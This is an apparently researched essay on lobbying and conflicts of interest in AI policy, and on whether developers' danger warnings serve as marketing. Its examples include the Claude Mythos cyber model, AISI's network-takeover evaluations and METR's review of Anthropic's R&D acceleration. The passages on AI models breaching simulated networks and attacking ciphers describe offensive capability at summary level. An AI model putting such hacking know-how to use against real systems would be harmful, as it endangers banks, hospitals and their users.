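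In a third letter, also from 2022, President Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien and two other former officials warned congressional leaders that China would welcome any action that weakened the American technology industry. Fang (2024), in *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*, found tax records showing that CCIA had paid O'Brien's consulting firm at least $1,012,500, which the letter didn't mention. CCIA went on citing O'Brien's worries about China as though they came from a neutral expert.

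American Edge organised the same kind of support on a larger scale. Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* describes how it worked:

1. Facebook supplied the money. The group's first tax return listed a single donation of $4 million, and a Facebook spokesperson had already told the *Washington Post* that the company was contributing.
2. American Edge recruited former officials from both parties. Townsend and James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had commanded NATO's forces, led its national security board.
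3. It gave eight of its 24 member organisations grants of $7,500 to $25,000, and several of them published columns or reports that supported its case. The Lexington Institute, a think tank, got the largest grant and disclosed the funding on the last page of its report.
4. It commissioned opinion polls for its board members to quote. Stavridis and Townsend cited one in which 81% of voters thought it dangerous for the US to fall behind in technology.
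5. It bought television advertisements and sponsored newsletters that congressional staff read. Politico's marketing department said that one of them, *Morning Tech*, reached 82% of Senate offices.

Facebook was meanwhile running advertisements under its own name that welcomed new internet regulation, but not antitrust reform. The Tech Transparency Project campaigns against the big platforms, and its parent organisation has taken money from Oracle, a rival of Google. That is a conflict of interest, but anyone can check the tax return.

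American Edge turned to AI in 2024, spending between $150,000 and $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook advertisements from February to June, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. One advertisement called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". By then the group had received $38 million from Meta, formerly Facebook, and another $47.5 million from a donor it did not have to name. When Transformer asked about the campaign, the group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, replied that "numerous intelligence officials" had warned against losing America's competitive edge. He didn't name the officials or mention that some had sat on the group's advisory board.

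In May 2025 American Edge spent a seven-figure sum on a television advertisement about the AI race with China. The advertisement claimed that whichever country dominates "both open- and closed-source artificial intelligence" will define the future (Axios, 2025). Meta was then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, so the mention of open source also promoted Meta's products. That November a new trade group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, appointed former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former congressman Garret Graves as co-chairs. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) reports that the coalition's members include Meta, Microsoft, Google and ExxonMobil, and that it too promises to strengthen America's security "in the AI race against China".

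O'Brien's firm now also has an AI practice group, according to American Global Strategies' *Robert C. O'Brien*. In May 2026 American Global Strategies (2026) published a long essay warning that China is about to take the lead in AI and calling for light regulation and a five-to-ten-year pause on conflicting state AI laws. The essay names no client, and nothing shows that anybody paid for it. It suggests that export controls on general-purpose AI "may already have outlived their usefulness", which is odd given its warning, since a firm this worried about China might be expected to want advanced chips kept out of Chinese hands. It also asks for lenient antitrust enforcement and the freedom to train models on copyrighted material.

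Some analysts with nothing to sell agree with the essay about chips, because they think controls push China to make its own. The essay also makes proposals that few would call self-serving, such as working with allies on AI safety research. But Yandle's advice about bootleggers was to look at the details of a rule, and most of the details in the essay's proposals would suit large American technology companies.

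In the summer of 2026, some people who favour building AI quickly began to argue that China was also behind the opposition to it. OpenAI, which needs a great many data centres, reported that people in China had used its models for influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) used the report to argue that Beijing had interfered in the dispute over data centres. Senator Tom Cotton, citing a think tank, asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of groups for foreign influence, though he acknowledged that prosecutors had charged none of them under the foreign agents law. The operations may well be real, but they are very weak evidence of why people in a particular town don't want a data centre next to them. A resident who worries about electricity bills can't easily prove that the worry didn't come from foreign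 influence.

### Officials with money in AI

Former officials can only ask for policies, but some serving officials and advisers have helped make AI policy while holding investments in AI companies.

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade, became the founding chairman of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board in 2016. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. AI Today (2025) calls this "a second act as a public servant". The commission's 2021 final report presented AI as a contest with China and called for federal spending on non-military AI research to rise to $32 billion a year. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, and that he had not disclosed them publicly. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics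 rule.

Schmidt can be defended on the grounds that Congress wanted people who understood the technology, and nearly all of them had worked in the industry. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also sat on the commission, so its ties to the industry were plain. Schmidt has also said publicly that AI could kill a great many people, and his commission recommended tighter controls on the equipment for making advanced chips. But it played down the case for going slowly. A reader of its report could have found out that Schmidt used to run Google, but not that he was buying into AI start-ups while the commission worked. Those investments bear more directly on a recommendation to spend billions on AI than his former job does.

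David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's part-time special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He argued for light regulation, and in January 2026 he warned that America could lose the AI race because of too much "pessimism" (Bove, 2026). He also accused Anthropic of stoking fear to win favourable rules.

US law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but it allows a waiver when their financial interest is "not so substantial" that it would likely affect their work. The White House gave Sacks two waivers. The first, in March 2025, covered policy for the whole "digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. The second covered AI.

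By then, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, as Weiss (2025) reports in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). That number may overstate their financial interest in AI, since almost every software start-up now has some tie to AI and many of the stakes could be tiny.

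The waivers depended on the size of Sacks's stakes, which the public can't check. His ethics filings don't give the value of what he kept or the dates he sold the rest, according to a *New York Times* investigation, *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public that these were "sham ethics waivers" with no rigorous analysis behind them. A White House spokeswoman replied that Sacks had dealt with potential conflicts and that his insights were "an invaluable asset". Both could be right, because an adviser can be useful to a president and still have a financial reason to prefer one policy.

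Members of Congress also suspected that Sacks was staying too long. A special government employee may work only 130 days a year, and in a letter that Senator Warren's office (2025) published in September, they asked how many he had used. Reuters reported that he left the post in March 2026, saying his time was up. He then became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen, according to The Daily Signal. In June, Sacks said on television that an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could make America lose the AI race. Fox Business introduced him by his former title in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

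Sacks gave a reason that people can judge without knowing his portfolio. He said America is "only six to nine months ahead of China". The FDA aims to review an ordinary new medicine in about ten months, so a regulator that slow could use up the whole lead if Chinese developers kept going. The lead is a much weaker argument against a law that makes developers publish a safety plan or report accidents, which might delay them by a few weeks. Most people who use the race with China as an argument don't say how much delay the rule in question would cause.

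### Executives and researchers in one letter

In September 2024 Meta organised an open letter on Europe's AI rules. Several dozen people signed it, including Zuckerberg, the heads of Spotify, SAP and Ericsson, a Prada executive, and researchers. They warned that Europe would miss the benefits of AI because its regulators were inconsistent, and they asked for quick, clear and uniform decisions. The letter came out ten days after Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, when officials in Brussels were already worrying about growth.

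Its best-known scientific signatory was Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He was also Meta's chief AI scientist, and the letter disclosed this, whereas O'Brien's tie was hidden. The year before, according to Transformer, LeCun had signed a letter to the White House criticising President Biden's executive order on AI.

The signatories' main complaint was that data protection authorities had left companies unsure which data they could use to train models under privacy law. In June of that year, Meta had postponed a plan to train its AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish regulator asked it to. The signatories presented the issue as whether Europe would have a future in AI. A reader who cares a lot about growth and little about old posts would naturally side with Meta, and might never learn that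 the dispute involved people's posts.

Spotify and SAP had their own reasons to sign. They build products on other companies' models, so they are at a real disadvantage if they can't get the newest ones in Europe. Dealing with privacy regulators who disagree from country to country is also tiresome. But Meta had the most to gain from the decision about old posts, and its name was one among dozens. A letter like this can show that many people agree on a sentence, but not how many refused to sign or how many signatories cared about the part that mattered most to the organiser.

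### Sceptics quoted without their qualifications

A company doesn't have to pay an independent sceptic, as the chip maker found with its retired generals. The two best known in AI are probably Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly. They also argued that governments shouldn't base policy on the fear that a superintelligent machine will escape control.

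In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI is minor. They expect it to do damage through bias, lost jobs and the concentration of power. They want governments to gather much better evidence about its harms and make society more resilient to shocks. A lobbyist could still use the title alone to suggest that AI is like most products and doesn't need its own laws. An official who quotes only their doubts about superintelligence leaves out what they want governments to do.

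There is little evidence that firms or officials have misquoted the essay in this way. Sacks's complaint about pessimism resembles parts of it, but many investors held the same view before the essay appeared in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands, so a company could fairly cite them against a strict licensing scheme, but not against a duty to report accidents.

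A better-documented case comes from social media. Meta gave a group of academics special access to its data on elections, and one of the resulting studies led to many headlines suggesting that Facebook's algorithm does not drive polarization. The researchers had warned against such a sweeping interpretation. Jones and Sunderland (2025) argue in *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* that Meta got its result by narrowing the question to whether Facebook was the unambiguous cause of polarization. Few things are the unambiguous cause of anything so complicated, so the answer was bound to be no. Jones and Sunderland work for Issue One, a group that campaigns for stricter technology laws, but readers can check their argument by comparing the study with the headlines.

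### The case for the speakers

Rules on AI do have drawbacks, and people with no stake in the industry worry about them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked at earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and found that Congress generally overrode state laws to stop conflicting rules from splitting up a national industry, to keep one unusual state from setting policy for everyone, or to use federal expertise, especially on security. All three aims are respectable and could apply to AI. A small company that sells software in fifty states would suffer more from fifty different laws than Google would.

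R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks Congress to suspend certain state AI laws for a limited period while it works out a national framework. If Congress took years to finish the framework, or never did, companies would face neither state nor federal rules in the areas the suspension covered. A person can accept everything in the Carnegie Endowment's history and still want the national rule in place before state laws are suspended.

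Many of the speakers also held their views before they had a financial reason to. O'Brien was a fierce critic of China while he was in the White House, before CCIA paid his firm. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company and kept saying that fears of AI taking over were misplaced. Investors like Sacks may well have been optimistic about AI before they invested in it, since people who think AI will do a great deal of good tend to buy shares in it. Making Sacks sell all his shares would not have changed his mind about AI pessimism.

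This is a good defence against the charge that someone bought their opinions, but a weaker one against the charge of a conflict of interest, which gives people a reason not to change their minds later. O'Brien could have been entirely sincere about China and still have found it awkward, after being paid a million dollars, to conclude that competition among app stores would do America no harm. Sincerity also doesn't excuse leaving the payment out of the letter, because readers couldn't then decide for themselves whether it mattered.

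Critics sometimes treat agreement with industry as evidence of industry's influence, though people can agree with a company without being influenced by it. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, calls an essay by the policy scholars Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer "the Big Tech position". Frazier and Thierer had argued that a patchwork of state laws could weaken America against China. The article answers their argument and grants that they have a point, but the label may lead readers to skip that part.

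Officials can come to agree with an industry in the ordinary course of their work. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reports that in September 2026 the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, and several AI executives urged the G20 countries to regulate AI lightly. Most governments want their own companies to sell more abroad, and the industry did not need to mislead Kratsios for him to want this too.

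Who officials hear from can also matter even when no one misleads them. Tanglis and O'Grady, who work for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 lobbyists, about a quarter of all those registered with the federal government, worked on AI at least once in 2025. Counting a lobbyist once for each client, they found that 82% of the work was for companies or their trade groups. The numbers are somewhat inflated, because a lobbyist who mentioned AI once among twenty other subjects counts in full. Still, suppose eight of a congressional aide's ten meetings on an AI bill are with businesses. Even if all eight are honest and accurate about what the bill would cost them, the aide will learn much more about compliance than about the people the bill is meant to protect.

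## Are AI developers' warnings of danger a sales strategy?

Some companies with money in AI play up the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that the technology they build could lead to human extinction. Many critics think these warnings are another way of selling the technology, but they disagree about how the strategy works.

One explanation is that warnings of danger make a product seem powerful. A painter who reads that a solvent burns skin in seconds will put on gloves, but will also expect it to strip old varnish. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that anyone who proclaims that a technology can destroy civilization also vouches for its "immense power, inevitability, and, therefore, market value". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus summarizes the routine as "Scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude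 Mythos*.

Another explanation is that alarm diverts attention from the harm AI does now. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. He thinks AI companies talk so much about future catastrophe that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and that this tactic improves on the tobacco industry's demand for more research. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says the company's safety policies have always concentrated on possible catastrophes and neglected ordinary harms such as chatbot errors.

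David Sacks, the investor who advised the White House on AI, thinks developers warn of danger to win rules that burden their rivals. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Yew and Judge (2025) argue instead in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use their safety work to steer regulators away from binding law and towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

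Sacks blames safety talk for too much regulation, while Yew and Judge blame it for too little. A company might pursue different aims in California and Brussels, but a single warning can't both strengthen and weaken the same bill. The warnings could also be true under any of the four explanations.

### GPT-2 and the extinction statement

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly small research laboratory, announced a model called GPT-2 that could continue any text a user gave it. OpenAI released only a small version at first, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

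Marcus counts this as the first instance of the routine. He points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, were among those who wrote the announcement. The events fit his description, but they also fit OpenAI's own account, since the laboratory had called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, but it did need investors, so publicity was useful to it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The fear was at least premature, because GPT-2 wrote too badly to do much damage. Cheap machine-written spam arrived with later models.

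The best-known warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Kayser-Bril describes it as the work of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both signed it, but so did many academics, politicians, philanthropists and people from civil society who don't share the executives' interests, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

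The mix of executives and scientists helped everyone who signed. A chief executive who says his industry might kill people sounds more disinterested when Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, signs the same warning, and Hinton's worry was bigger news because the industry's leaders shared it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement in a speech. According to Kayser-Bril, she praised the "voluntary rules" of American AI companies a few seconds later. Her speech gave the statement very valuable publicity, and nothing suggests that any company paid for it.

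Kayser-Bril treats the speech as a success for both diversion and self-regulation. He notes that the Commission's documents from 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among AI's risks, and says that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act a few months after the speech. But the Act that became law in 2024 set rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had not done. If the executives hoped that talk of extinction would spare them binding rules in Europe, it did not. Kayser-Bril doubts that they had a plan. He thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked and kept telling it.

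He also points to a March 2023 letter in which Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models. None of the executives who signed it stopped work. That makes them look insincere, especially Musk, who started an AI company the same year. But a person can sincerely want everyone to stop and still be unwilling to stop alone, just as countries are often unwilling to disarm alone.

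### Claude Mythos and the bank chiefs

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The company said it would not release the model to the public for that reason. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 40 technology companies and a few others, such as JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair the most important software before other developers built similar models.

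Within four days, the warning had passed through the hands of some of the most trusted financial officials in the world:

1. Anthropic briefed senior US officials before the announcement, according to a source in the Reuters report carried as RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*.
2. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest American banks and urged them to defend their systems. The chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were invited. Many were already in Washington for another meeting.
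3. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting, which it called another sign of how seriously regulators took the possibility of a new kind of cyberattack.
4. The Bank of Canada met that country's lenders about Mythos, and the Bank of England reportedly planned to do the same.
5. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on Fox News that the government was "taking every step we can". He included Anthropic's agreement to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", so the company's own decision now sounded like a government precaution.
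6. The news agency AFP cited the meeting in an article on whether the warnings were fair or hype, which appeared as The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells*.

By then, newspapers had cited a Treasury secretary and three central banks on the danger. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported that the Treasury or the Fed had tested Mythos, and the officials may all have relied on what Anthropic told them. If they did, what looked to readers like four independent sources was only one.

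The officials had no obvious wish to do Anthropic a favour. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence showed that the worry was about the financial system, not that dispute. This makes collusion unlikely, but the officials were not necessarily good judges of software. Bessent had reason to hold the meeting even if he only thought Anthropic might be right, because a Treasury secretary who ignores a true warning about the banks is in far more trouble than one who holds an unnecessary meeting.

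Several sceptics accepted that the danger was real but criticised how Anthropic presented it. Sacks said the world had "no choice but to take the cyber threat associated with Mythos seriously", then complained of the company's "history of scare tactics". Alex Stamos, who works for a security start-up, agreed that the threat from AI hackers was real but made fun of Anthropic's "marketing schtick", which pairs cute cartoons with products supposedly too dangerous to use. Security firms, which had their own reasons to welcome the alarm, were less inclined to mock it.

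Khlaaf doubted the claims themselves. According to the AI Now Institute's press page, she called the announcement "a marketing post" and objected that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with any existing security tool or given a false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, made a related complaint. Anthropic's launch post referred to thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, but the 244-page technical document published with it contained no count of them.

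According to Ottenheimer's blog, Anthropic later said that Mythos had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752 reports and confirmed 90.6% of them, or about 1,590. If the checked reports were typical of the serious ones, about 5,600 of the 6,202 would be real, but Anthropic's partners may have checked the most promising ones first. Khlaaf was right to ask for this rate in April, though it turned out to be much better for Anthropic than her criticism might have led people to expect.

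Two months after the announcement, Anthropic added some guardrails and put Mythos on general sale. Marcus took this as proof that the company had "played the media like a fiddle", and noted that its valuation had jumped in the meantime. The jump shows that the alarm didn't hurt the company, though investors had other reasons to like Anthropic that spring. The release proves less than Marcus thinks, because Glasswing was meant to give defenders a temporary head start. Someone who believed the April warning would have expected a release once the repairs were under way, and so would someone who thought the warning was staged, so it's better to look at what the model could do.

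### What outsiders found when they tested it

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one set, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, also Anthropic's, averaged 16.

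These results confirm that Mythos was unusually capable at hacking, but they don't confirm everything that people said about it in April. AFP reported a warning from Anthropic and its partners that hackers could use such a model to bring down banks, hospitals or national infrastructure within hours. AISI's tests neither confirm nor rule that out. The test networks had no staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it a way in. It couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, which presumably include those of large banks.

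The institute's next results made the original warning more credible. In May it tested a newer version of Mythos, which took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also took over a simulated industrial system in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had failed to do (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had estimated in November 2025 that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos within weeks of the April announcement, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic had something no competitor could match, but consistent with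 Anthropic's stated reason for the limited release, that others would soon catch up.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a second set of alarming results. The first was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos and one researcher, who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, took about 60 hours to find an attack that halves its effective key size. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The second result was a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. Nobody can carry out this attack in practice, because it requires getting 2^105 messages of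 the attacker's choice encrypted.

Anthropic wrote in the opening summary that neither result affected any system in use, and in the next few paragraphs that no software would have to change. A company that only wanted to frighten people would have made this hard to find. Anthropic also published code for the HAWK attack that other cryptographers could run. It had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June, so the people with the most reason to dispute it had several weeks to look for a mistake.

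The same post is also a good advertisement. It tells potential customers that Claude can do cryptography "at the level of top experts" and that each result cost about $100,000 in usage fees, an amount a research manager can budget for. Anthropic could not leave out everything that helps it sell Claude without leaving out the findings.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

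- more hype and investment in AI;
- public debate about policy in which technology executives dominate and argue for self-regulation;
- companies that frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders who concentrate their legislation on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

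Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and frightened people at about the same time. More money might also pay for work on present harms.

Executives have a large say in AI policy, but executives have also had a large say in many other industries, including tobacco and energy, where they played down the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the AI executives' influence comes from their wealth and position. They grant that executives who argue for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but call this ordinary corporate behaviour.

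One paper finds little evidence that companies frame discussion around the future. It notes that Google's chief executive called the biased output of the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the tool offline, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about danger would be unlikely to silence its own employees. Frightening lawmakers would also be a risky way to avoid regulation.

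California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

Swoboda and colleagues argue against the second premise, saying that attention isn't a fixed quantity and that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while worry about extinction rose. Experiments summarised in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* are consistent with this, since people who read about existential risk became no less concerned about immediate harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data might do a lot about bias but nothing about extinction risk.

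The analysis is careful, but its evidence is weaker than its reasoning. One apology from Google can't show what companies usually talk about, and most of the examples date from 2023 and 2024. Co-author Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and organised the March 2023 letter. That is a conflict of interest, though the paper states his affiliation on its first page and readers can check each step of the argument.

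It also answers a broad claim about public debate, but not Khlaaf's narrower complaint about how one company directs its effort. Politicians may have passed plenty of laws on deepfakes while Anthropic's safety staff gave too little thought to everyday errors. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle this, such as how a developer divides its safety budget between catastrophes and ordinary harms.

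The argument that warnings about future AI risks distract from present harms doesn't fit Mythos. Criminals already break into hospitals and banks, and they have used Claude in fraud schemes and in the theft of Mexican government data. A bank chief who returned from Washington and ordered a software update was dealing with a present harm.

### Rules for rivals, or no rules?

Sacks made his accusation on X on 14 October 2025, in reply to a post by Jack Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". The quarrel seems to have been over SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to be open about their safety practices and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major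 AI company to publicly support the bill, and OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it".

Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things, would have preferred a single federal standard, and had backed a state law only because Congress was slow. He compared the law to the labels on food and medicine, and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone.

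Yandle advised looking for the bootlegger in the details of a rule, and the details of SB 53 count against Sacks. A law written to protect established companies would exempt them or set a fixed cost that small ones couldn't afford. SB 53 puts its main duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic. Anthropic may still gain a little, because it already published much of what the law requires and some of its big competitors had more to change. But that would be an advantage over large companies such as Meta, not the start-ups Sacks said he was defending. His own investments also gave him an interest in the matter.

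Yew and Judge have better evidence for their version, because they quote the companies. When California considered an earlier and tougher bill in 2024, Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science of testing AI "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI told officials in 2023 to help mature "nascent" methods of evaluation. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have given up the tobacco industry's call for more research, but these statements sound rather like it. The companies were sure enough of the danger to warn the public, but they asked lawmakers to wait because they were unsure how to measure it.

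In Yew and Judge's account, while lawmakers wait, the companies develop the tests, become the authorities on them, and make voluntary promises such as "if our model can do X, we will add safeguard Y". Regulators then come to see self-governance as reasonable. Yew and Judge don't argue that the tests are useless or the companies insincere. Both are affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which itself works on AI safety, so it would be hard to accuse them of thinking the subject is a fraud.

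They show what safety testing can do for a company, but not that any legislature dropped a binding rule because of it. The companies also had a point that a law prescribing a test nobody yet knows how to run could lock in a bad one for years. And after his letter, Amodei wrote later that summer that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

By November 2026 Amodei was asking for substantial binding regulation. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his proposals that government agencies or bodies they license test every frontier model, that outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee, and that the government be able to block dangerous releases and training runs. These requests would be strange if he were trying to escape regulation. But a company risks little by asking for a law that Congress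 is unlikely to pass, and Anthropic's lobbying when a real bill reaches a committee will be better evidence.

### What Anthropic said about its own speed

If developers warn of danger to increase sales, they would probably exaggerate whatever sounds dangerous. Anthropic had a good opportunity to do this in August 2026, when it published a report on the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. Many researchers consider this use of AI one of the most worrying developments, because each model could help build a stronger one faster than people can check the results.

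Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in a private version it showed to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

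Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed this early warning threshold. METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's previous report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low".

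METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators weren't unanimous, and a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. News coverage left out much of this caution. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said only that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year before.

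This fits poorly with the theory that developers' warnings are advertising. If Anthropic had wanted to look frighteningly powerful before selling shares, it would have had reason to play up its figure of 1.97, but it described the figure as less than two. That description also raises a problem for Anthropic. It matched the company's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the company's doubt on the one question where that doubt would have made its policy apply. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published assessment, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but the public now has to take METR's word for the conclusion.

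Anthropic soon changed its position. In early November, it said in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not worked on the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

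These episodes suggest a more modest charge than critics usually make. In April, Anthropic loudly publicized a danger that customers could pay it to help with, but in August it said little about one that affected its own freedom to continue its work. With only two cases, this could easily be chance, and the HAWK post, which plainly stated what the attack couldn't do, shows that the company can also publicize a danger accurately.

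### The training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Months earlier, Marcus had written that the company would "probably never in a million years" pause on its own. The delay of about six weeks is short, but it counts somewhat against his prediction.

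Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, put the delay into its model of AI progress and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while the training run waits, and the researchers can apply what they learn once the run starts.

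Amodei's other promise matters more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. The group estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

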